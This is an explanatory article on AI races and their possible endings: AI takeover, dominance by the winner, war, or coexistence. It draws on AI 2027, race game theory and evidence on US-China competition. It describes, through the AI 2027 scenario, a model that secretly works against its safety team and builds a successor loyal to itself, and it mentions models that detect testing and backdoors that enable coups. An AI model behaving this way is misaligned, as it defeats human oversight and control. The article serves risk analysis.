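# How an AI race could end in AI takeover, dominance by the winner, or war

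## What an AI race is and the three ways it can end

An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up its work on artificial intelligence because it expects to lose something important if another side gets there first. The sides can be companies, states, or companies with a state behind them. Researchers in AI safety and international relations worry mostly about three outcomes. Developers in a hurry may build AI systems that escape human control. One side may win outright and hold power that nobody else can check. Or the side that is falling behind may attack, starting a war. A race can also end without any of these, with several powers still able to check one another and humans still in control of AI.

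### One race followed to its endings

The most widely read account of such a race is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario accompanied by forecasts. It follows two invented companies, the US leader OpenBrain and its main Chinese rival DeepCent, month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it as their best guess after about 25 tabletop exercises. They have since pushed their dates back, so the story's dates deserve less trust than its sequence of events.

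In the story, the Chinese leadership starts to merge the country's AI researchers into a collective around DeepCent in mid-2026. The collective later obtains the stolen weights of an OpenBrain model, which are the numbers that make up a trained system. By August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. China has about 10% of the world's AI computing power, and American companies have 70%. In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and they ask the company to shelve it. The evidence is circumstantial, and their opponents reply that a pause could give China the lead. In October, the dispute goes before a committee of company and government representatives.

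In one version, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Officials come to rely on the successor, and within a few months humans have lost their last plausible chance to regain control. In the other version, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and a very small group of people keeps control of the technology. Rodriguez and Cox said in a 2026 podcast episode that *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

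Neither version ends in a war, but a small change to the story would add one. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. Hawks in Beijing are urging action against Taiwan, the source of more than 80% of American AI chips, and Chinese overtures about arms control have led nowhere. If China's leaders had decided that autumn that the gap would only widen, and had acted on that belief, the same race, with the same two-month gap, would have become a war between nuclear powers. The technology and the gap are identical in all three cases, which differ only by one committee vote and one decision in Beijing. That is some reason to be cautious about predicting how a race will end from the size of the lead.

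### Who races, and for what

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain races against both DeepCent and its American competitors. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario on the AI Futures blog, two of those competitors trail the leader by only one month. Firms can also compete in ways that states can't. The trailing American companies in *AI 2027* lobby for regulation that would slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support.

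States can race directly. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 that the United States fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Firms can also race with state backing. The fictional race ends up this way on both sides, through nationalisation in China and through contracts and a joint oversight committee in the United States. The players can therefore change during a race.

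Most countries are not competing in the AI race. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, describes the race as winner-takes-all only for the United States and China, while other countries can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models at home. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic and argues that a middle power can do little more than ally itself with one superpower and hope. For this to work, the superpower would have to win, keep control of its AI, avoid a war, and then choose to respect an ally that had no means left to object.

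An AI race differs from ordinary competition in that each side fears what its rival would do with the lead. A newsletter from RAND, the American research organisation, describes how the United States and China could each choose to push for AGI as fast as possible, afraid that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge. A country that merely wants to stay ahead in technology generally need not be racing in this sense. Political speech can easily blur this distinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which leaves open what there is to win.

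### Why coming first might be worth so much

The case for a very large prize has several steps, and each has its own term.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary. The think tank CNAS, in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), gives the general definition as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, while Rendall and colleagues require AI to do most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans. A few people think AGI already exists, and under a loose enough definition they may be right, so an announcement of AGI means little until one knows which definition the speaker is using. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

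AI progress could speed up quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and the improved systems do that work better. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this with a multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary progress in algorithms that a company makes in one week with the help of its AI. In their story, OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027, 25 in August and 50 in September. DeepCent's multiplier that August is 10. At a multiplier of 25, a two-month lead equals about four years of ordinary progress (2 × 25 = 50 months), so even a short lead could frighten a defence ministry.

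Even in the story, two things slow the process. Only about half of AI progress comes from algorithms. The rest comes from more computing power, which the AI systems do not speed up, so making algorithmic progress 10 times as fast makes overall progress about five times as fast. And 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, speed up research only fiftyfold because they have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Outside fiction, Rendall and colleagues see early stages of the loop in the role AI coding agents now play in AI engineering. They also report the sceptics' answer that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

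This route ends in a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the term more strictly, requiring that the holder also be able to keep the position indefinitely. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could coerce its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, whereas a state with a "strategic monopoly" would nullify deterrence and could subject its rivals to its will. Only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such an advantage would require military capability to leap very fast, since rivals could match a gradual rise, and that the new capability would have to defeat the nuclear deterrents that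 now protect the great powers.

Nobody knows whether AI can give the winner such an advantage, but a race requires only that governments or firms believe it can, or believe that their rivals think so. That belief is also enough to make developers skimp on safety or a frightened state launch a missile attack. Of the three bad endings, only dominance by the winner requires the advantage to be real.

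### What can go wrong with the prize

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour rather than writing in goals directly. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour, so a system may act as intended in training and differently in use. Frontier systems can now often tell when they are being tested, which makes the difference harder to catch. The main worry is that a very capable system would harm people as a by-product of pursuing its goals, for instance by consuming resources they need. This would not require malice or consciousness, since training can produce strategic behaviour whether or not the system experiences anything.

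The other danger is an attack by the laggard. A state attacks preventively because it expects to be weaker later, and pre-emptively because it thinks the other side is about to strike. The literature on AI races often blurs the two. Katzke and Futerman, for example, write "preemptive" for a strike on data centres and chip plants before a rival has finished its superintelligence, which is a preventive attack by these definitions. The distinction matters because the warning signs differ. For a preventive attack, the sign to watch is the laggard's forecast of how far behind it will be. Pre-emptive attacks arise in a crisis, when forces are on alert, troops are moving and leaders have minutes to decide.

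People have considered preventive attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so the two cases are also evidence that states are reluctant to carry them out.

### The endings, by who holds control afterwards

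AI takeover is the ending in which AI systems hold control that humans cannot take back. It includes extinction and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but can no longer change course. Many writers call it loss of control, but that phrase also covers smaller events in which humans regain control, such as when a system breaks its rules or escapes its test environment and its developers then switch it off.

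Winner dominance is the ending in which one state, firm or small group holds power that no one else can check. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his description of a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, which would also include a superintelligence that had disempowered humanity. The same paper warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI overturns the existing authorities, perhaps through a backdoor that a single engineer inserted, so a democracy could win the race and still become a dictatorship.

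In an uncontrolled conflict, the race leads to a war, planned or accidental, that nobody can control. A limited strike that both governments contain does not count. War is also an awkward fit with the other endings because it is an event, while they are lasting conditions. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post that sorts race scenarios by who ends up in control, leaves war off its list of stable outcomes for roughly this reason. Its author supposes that a global nuclear war might set civilisation back by decades or centuries, after which the survivors would probably face a similar fork again.

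Coexistence is the remaining outcome, in which several sides keep enough power to check one another and humans stay in control. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the 2026 successor to *AI 2027*, gives an example in which the United States and China strike a verified deal against runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would scale up slowly and in the open under the plan. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) considers a less friendly world in which AI advances slowly because each country threatens to sabotage the others' projects. This would also count as coexistence for as long as it lasted. The paper also lists misuse, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with AI, among the great dangers. Misuse could accompany any of the endings and does not by itself decide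 who holds control.

### Alternatives, or hurdles in a row

Much of this goes back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the ideas that whoever builds superintelligence first could take over the world, that this possibility tempts rivals to attack beforehand, and that a system with the wrong goals could do harm as a side effect. Most of the papers that discuss the three endings together appeared between 2024 and 2026. Some were written in response to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in June 2024 that the United States should race and win.

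Katzke and Futerman, replying to him, use his own assumptions to argue against racing. If superintelligence would be militarily decisive, rivals have reason to attack the country building it. If it could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten its builder too. And if it would let its controllers dominate other states, it would also let them dominate their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, so their argument carries little weight with someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring such power, though that person has no reason to race for it either.

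Katzke and Futerman treat war, loss of control and the concentration of power as three successive barriers, all of which a state has to clear to win anything worth having. Amadori and colleagues present dominance, war and loss of control as alternative outcomes. In their account, a race will reach one of these if overwhelming AI is feasible and no international agreement prevents it. The lists differ slightly. Katzke and Futerman's last barrier is the loss of democracy inside the winning country, whereas Amadori and colleagues use "dominance" to mean the winner's domination of everyone else. The first of Rendall and colleagues' three dangers, being overtaken by a rival, is dominance from the loser's point of view.

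The descriptions of the three outcomes as "hurdles" and as "alternatives" are largely compatible. "Hurdles" refers to the stages of a race, and "alternatives" refers to its possible endings. A laggard that wants to prevent a decisive advantage has to attack before the leader gains one. If control fails, it does so when the system becomes too capable to restrain. Only a leader that has avoided both war and loss of control can dominate. The choice of description does affect how to read the probabilities. If control has a 30% chance of failing in races that get that far, the overall chance of takeover is below 30%, because war would stop some races first.

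Judging a particular race requires answering several questions, in an order where each answer informs the next. The first is who is racing and how close they are, since the gap affects both the leader's haste and the laggard's fear. The second is how much safety the sides are giving up for speed, which helps in judging the third, whether they would lose control of the resulting systems. If they would keep control, the next question is whether the lead would be decisive and who would hold it. The last is whether someone would attack. An attack would come early, but this question comes last because the laggard's decision depends on what it believes about all the others.

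## Establishing who is racing and how far apart they are

A race and ordinary competition can look alike from outside, since both involve large budgets, fast releases and talk of winning. Fear of the rival sets a race apart, so a side is racing if it would slow down without that fear. Outsiders cannot observe whether it would, so they have to infer it from what each side says, spends, hides and gives up.

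| What to look at | Points to a race | Points to ordinary competition |
|---|---|---|
| What it says | Leaders describe a finish line and call second place intolerable | Leaders talk about growth, productivity and market share |
| What it spends | Money and chips flow into a few projects aimed at AGI | Spending follows customers and spreads over many uses |
| What it hides | Researchers cannot travel or publish, and the best models stay in-house | Developers publish models for anyone to download |
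| What it gives up | Leaders drop safety rules or export sales to stay ahead | Leaders keep the rules and sell to the rival |

Giving something up is the strongest evidence, and statements are the weakest, because they are easy to make and the speaker usually wants something. But any of these signs can mislead. For example, a developer that is behind may publish its models to catch up, since outsiders then improve them for free.

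### The race among firms

A race among the leading American AI companies is easier to establish. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a sceptic of the US-China race who still accepts that there is a race to AGI "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, puts the frontier companies' combined investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. These companies also keep some of their best work in-house and try to stop others from copying the models they release.

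The best evidence of a race comes from a recent attempt to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for pacing frontier AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Amodei and Altman have since written that their companies slowed internal development in recent months. Altman added that slowing had done real competitive harm. A firm with no close rival would lose little by slowing, so this harm is a sign of a race. The firms' willingness to accept it suggests the race has limits, though both executives are describing their own companies.

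A firm that comes second may lose customers, investors and staff, but it does not face conquest. It can hire the winner's researchers, lobby for rules that hold the winner back, or sell itself to a richer company. The race among firms is therefore useful for understanding haste in AI development, but much less so for understanding war. Firms do, however, invoke the contest between states, where the stakes are higher. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei both link the prospects of a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has also cited the race between states to argue against rules on training AI with copyrighted material.

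### What the United States says and does

American officials say openly that they are racing. In 2024 a congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, though the commission had no power to fund one. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Members of Congress from both parties use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China.

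President Trump repeated the claim to leadership on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as calling the United States "the world leader in superintelligence". Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said in September that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Anyone reading official statements from late 2026 has to check whether the speaker means AI in general or AI that far exceeds human abilities.

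The government's actions are less consistent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how, after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, influential people around the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. Policy then concentrated on denying China advanced chips, as one would expect of a government in a race. Officials under Trump disagree about the goal. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, while he was the White House's lead on AI, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology.

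For Sacks, winning means gaining market share, which is compatible with selling chips to China. Rendall and colleagues cite Washington's repeated loosening of export controls, including permission to ship Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as a sign that the government has not consistently adopted a racing posture. A government that expected the next few years to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. US firms therefore seem to be racing to AGI, while the government mostly talks about racing and has taken real but uneven measures to support it.

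### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, makes the best-known case against a US-China race in a chapter titled "The most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper he wrote with three co-authors, traces how the technology industry used the story to win military contracts and looser regulation. One of the four then wrote the Transformer article, which sets out much of the evidence about China.

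Some of that evidence concerns the story's origins. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI and now Meta's chief AI officer, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times. The people telling the story stood to gain from it, but that does not make it false, since arms makers also profit from real threats.

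China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, aims to spread AI through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 contains one cautious phrase about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". The state has not pooled the country's computing power, and Transformer considers such pooling necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that making language models larger will lead to AGI, and think an AI system would first need a body to act in the physical world.

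A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, so the lack of any mention in the AI+ Initiative is, by itself, weak evidence that none exists. The absence of pooled chips is stronger evidence, because a state can't race at this scale without concentrating chips somewhere. The funding gap is harder to interpret. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. That gap may reflect a lack of capital and chips as much as a lack of ambition, and the comparison covers only two companies.

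The sceptical case also has fewer independent sources than its citations suggest. The chapter, the 2026 paper and the Transformer article share authors, and Rendall and colleagues draw on the first two. Some support does come from elsewhere. The Wire China calls the claim of an escalating race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading". *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, attributes the cold war framing largely to officials and pundits who treat AI as a matter of national security.

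Other signs do suggest a race. *The three main doctrines* cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, the kind of secrecy one expects in a race. On 26 November 2026, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank tied to China's intelligence services, wrote on the front page of a Communist Party newspaper that security competition was moving from a contest of equipment to a "contest of algorithms". Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he also accused unnamed countries of using their technological lead to contain adversaries, and called for less dependence on foreign technology. His article is good evidence of rivalry but poor evidence of a race to AGI, because he was writing mainly about detecting threats at home, from deepfakes to financial shocks.

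Chinese AI companies are closer to the race that Americans describe. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls the idea of AI improving itself very plain. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they are working towards the start of an intelligence explosion without expecting it to end in the superintelligence that Americans fear.

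The Party's worries about AI have grown. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's top intelligence agency, reportedly warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power (The News International, *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact*, 2026). In mid-November an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may see it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

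The newest evidence comes from an AI governance forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Xie (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, that its official theme was trustworthy, safe and inclusive AI. Senior Chinese figures were in effect asked to join the slowdown that Amodei and Altman want, and they declined. Gao Wen, who directs a major state laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount" and would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with mandatory reporting of incidents.

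Neither man, in the reported remarks, gave fear of an American victory as his reason. Chinese diplomatic statements are similar. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson said in June that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". In July Xi Jinping said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Statements like these deserve little weight, since a country that is behind gains from openness whatever its intentions.

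Evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that China is developing AI quickly for its own reasons and has shown no clear intention of reaching superintelligence first. A country that speeds up out of fear of a rival may slow down when the rival does, but a country that wants AI for growth doesn't have that reason to slow down. An American pause would therefore probably not lead China to pause unless the two governments agreed on one.

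China's stance could also change. Rendall and colleagues warn that the country may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold, and a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the AI Action Plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Signs of a change would be the state taking over the country's scattered computing power, Chinese developers deciding to stop publishing their models, or a Party document making it a goal to reach AGI before others do.

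### Measuring the public gap

The gap exists whether or not both sides are racing, and it is most useful when measured as a time lag: the time between the leader's first model reaching a given score on a test and the laggard's first model doing so. A difference in scores is harder to use, because ten points may take a month to gain on one test and a year on another. The dates can come from groups that test many models in the same way, such as the research organisation Epoch AI or, for cyberattack skills, the UK government's AI Security Institute.

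China appears to trail the United States by months. According to oiip, open models, which anyone can download, consistently catch up with the frontier within months, and many leading Chinese models are open. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese developers are persistent pursuers whose distance behind the American models varies slightly, and they will probably follow closely even if an American company reaches superintelligence.

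However, the lag of open models differs from the lag of Chinese models, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. Using one figure for the other could overstate or understate the lag.

Rendall and colleagues note that AI capability can't be counted like missiles, and that current tests are imprecise and often fail to measure what they are meant to. Developers can train for well-known tests, which inflates the scores of whoever does it more. Once both sides score near the maximum, a test shows no gap even if one side is far ahead on harder work. Abilities are also uneven, so a laggard may be close behind in coding but much further behind in attacking computer networks. A defence ministry and an investor would therefore need different measurements.

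A lag can be measured only at levels the laggard has already reached. If the leader reached a new level five months ago and the laggard still hasn't matched it, the lag at that level is at least five months and may turn out to be ten. An average of only completed catch-ups therefore understates the lag whenever the gap is widening, which is when the laggard has most to fear.

The lags between firms are often too short for this method to measure precisely. If the lead changes every few releases, a snapshot mostly shows which firm released last. In that case, the time between one firm taking the lead and another overtaking it is a rough upper limit on the gap, provided both release their best models promptly.

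### Models that nobody outside has seen

Companies do not always release their best models promptly. Anthropic reported in late 2026 that an unreleased version of Claude, while attempting the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, had improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* adds that two mathematicians examined the result, which came with a formally verifiable proof. Until a company releases such a model, comparisons of released models understate what the company can do.

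What matters for control, power and war is the gap between the best systems each side has, released or not. It follows from three quantities:

internal gap = public gap + leader's holding time − laggard's holding time

The internal gap between two developers is the public gap plus the leader's holding time minus the laggard's, where holding time is how long a developer keeps a model before releasing it. If the public gap is six months, and the leader holds its models for three months while the laggard holds them for one, the internal gap is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 months. If both hold their models equally long, the two gaps are the same. A laggard with a secret project could even be ahead of an apparent leader that releases everything immediately.

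The time a company holds a model before release can change quickly. Competition for customers shortens it, while a dangerous capability or a government order lengthens it. The slowdown that Altman and Amodei describe affects the gap differently, because a company that delays training its next model gives up some of its lead without any publicly visible change.

Copying and theft both shrink a lead. A laggard can copy a released model by asking it large numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers, which costs less than building the same abilities from scratch. This works only on models the laggard can use, so it narrows the public gap but doesn't reach the leader's unreleased models. oiip expects that whether open models keep catching up will depend on the contest between companies protecting their models and rivals replicating them. A leader worried about copying has a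 reason to release less, which would widen the internal gap and make the public gap harder to judge.

Stealing the weights works on unreleased models too. The gap then shrinks to the time since the leader finished the stolen version, plus the time the thief needs to get it running. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. But the thief doesn't get the chips, staff or experience needed to build the next model, and a shortage of chips can widen the gap again over the following months. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese collective is still behind after its theft, with far fewer chips than its American rivals.

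### From readings to a gap in months

The following steps turn all this into an estimate. The example figures are invented.

1. Decide whose gap it is and in what ability. For two states, compare the best developer on each side that the government could actually call on. For the risk of war, use military or cyber skills where tests exist.
2. Measure the public lag at several levels of that ability. Suppose the lags are 4, 5 and 7 months. The middle value is 5. If the laggard has not yet matched the leader's newest level, record the time elapsed so far as a minimum.
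3. Estimate holding times from release histories, leaks and company statements. Suppose the leader holds models for 1 to 4 months and the laggard for 0 to 2.
4. Combine them. The smallest internal gap is 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 months, the largest is 7 + 4 − 0 = 11, and the middle values give 5 + 2.5 − 1 = 6.5.
5. Work out the gap after a theft separately. If the laggard could steal the newest model as soon as it was finished and needed a month to get it running, the gap would fall to about one month. Averaging this into the range would hide it.
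6. Note whether the lags are getting longer or shorter, and repeat the estimate after every major release.

In this example, the gap is 6 or 7 months, though it could be as short as 3 or as long as 11. A successful theft would cut it to about 1 month. These are calendar months, so if AI is already speeding up the leader's research, each one represents more than a month of ordinary progress.

The gap is worth calculating from each side's position, because the leader and the laggard each know their own holding time but have to guess the other's. Their honest estimates of the gap can therefore differ by months, and a frightened government will act on its own estimate.

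## Estimating how much safety is given up for speed

Time spent on precautions reduces a developer's lead. A developer that is six months ahead can do four months of thorough safety testing and still finish first. If the testing takes eight months, it has to skip some of it or let its rival pass. How much it skips depends on the size of its lead, how much it fears its rival's success, and what each side knows about the other. Most research on this trade-off uses mathematical models that are far simpler than any real race. Their probabilities are not forecasts, but the models help to show which factors matter and whether each one leads developers to skip more or less testing.

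### Why a leader cuts corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later researchers have extended the model. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

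A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity, meaning the loss from a rival's victory as a fraction of the loss from a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams and that each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just below s − gap. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − gap, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If the laggard stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e) × s to the laggard. Overtaking is the better choice for the laggard when

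s − gap > (1 − e) × s, that is, when s > gap / e

The leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below gap/e, or the laggard will pass it. Going lower would only add risk, so the leader chooses exactly gap/e, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − gap/e. If the gap is larger than e, the leader chooses full safety.

The gap is measured in units of safety, so a gap of 1 is a lead long enough for the leader to take every precaution and still draw level with a laggard that takes none. Armstrong and colleagues set the top team's safety at the gap divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.2 leads to disaster 80% of the time and a gap of 0.8 does so 20% of the time. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.2 leads to disaster 60% of the time, and any gap of 0.5 or more removes the risk.

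In this version of the model, the laggard never wins, and any disaster comes from the leader's AI. The laggard affects the risk only by staying close enough to make the leader hurry. Someone who assesses only the most reckless developer could therefore miss the source of the danger.

The 80% figure assumes that an AI built with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If the chance were only 50%, the two figures at an enmity of 1 would halve, to 40% and 10%. At lower enmity, the same change would reduce the risk by less than half. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the risk would fall from 60% to 40%, because the laggard would be less afraid to overtake and the leader would have to give up more safety to stay ahead.

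### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before the size of the gap in capability is known. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ, which represents how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 2, two teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The table gives the average chance of a disaster, calculated from their formulas.

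| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually add risk, since the best two out of five are likely to be closer in capability than two teams on their own. But they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team seldom beats four others.

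Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect of having more competitors, using a different model. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. They also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

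The risk is lowest when teams do not know their own capabilities, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only make its victory dangerous. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks. If they know everyone's, any two that are close together take risks, while a team with a comfortable lead has less need to. Learning everyone's capabilities as well as their own raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the bottom row of the table, but lowers it from 56% to 42% in the row above.

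Today's developers can compare released models on the same tests, but they know their own unreleased models much better than their rivals'. They are therefore somewhere between the middle and right-hand columns. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work, but that no longer describes developers well.

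### When the better side can still lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score wins even if its advantage is tiny. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck with a number m, which they call decisiveness. For two states, their formula for the leader's chance of winning comes to

1 / (1 + exp(−m × score lead))

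A side with a score lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck decides most of the outcome, states gain little by giving up safety, so they keep their precautions. They also find that a race is always at least as safe when states don't know their own capabilities as when they do. The effect of knowing a rival's capability depends on how decisive the race is. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness (m) is above about 6, and it is safer below that.

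The reason is that rivals who know they are closely matched respond quickly when luck starts to matter more. Each can see that giving up a little safety no longer secures the win, so both become more careful. A state that knows it is weak but doesn't know its rival's capabilities can't see this and keeps taking risks. Openness about capabilities can therefore be good or bad for safety, depending on how much luck matters in developing the technology, which nobody can measure directly.

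The 2013 model also leaves out danger from the loser's AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides' systems contribute to the risk. If the two contribute equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its own capability or its rival's, each side's safety can fall to 55% of its level in a race where only the winner's system matters. This happens because a state's precautions now partly protect it in the case where its rival has won, which it cares much less about. Counting both systems seems more realistic for AI, since the second developer will probably finish its system shortly after the first.

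Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with historical cases. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their findings on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take. Funding rose sharply, and the project later went ahead with the Trinity test although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, despite reassuring calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to rising decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war, which would have increased secrecy and haste anyway.

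Their missile example is more useful as a warning. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 more than 1,000. The example is little help in estimating lost safety, because the Americans built more missiles but did not necessarily build them less carefully. It does show that an exaggerated gap can speed up a race as much as a real one, which is a reason to be wary of claims that a rival is secretly far ahead.

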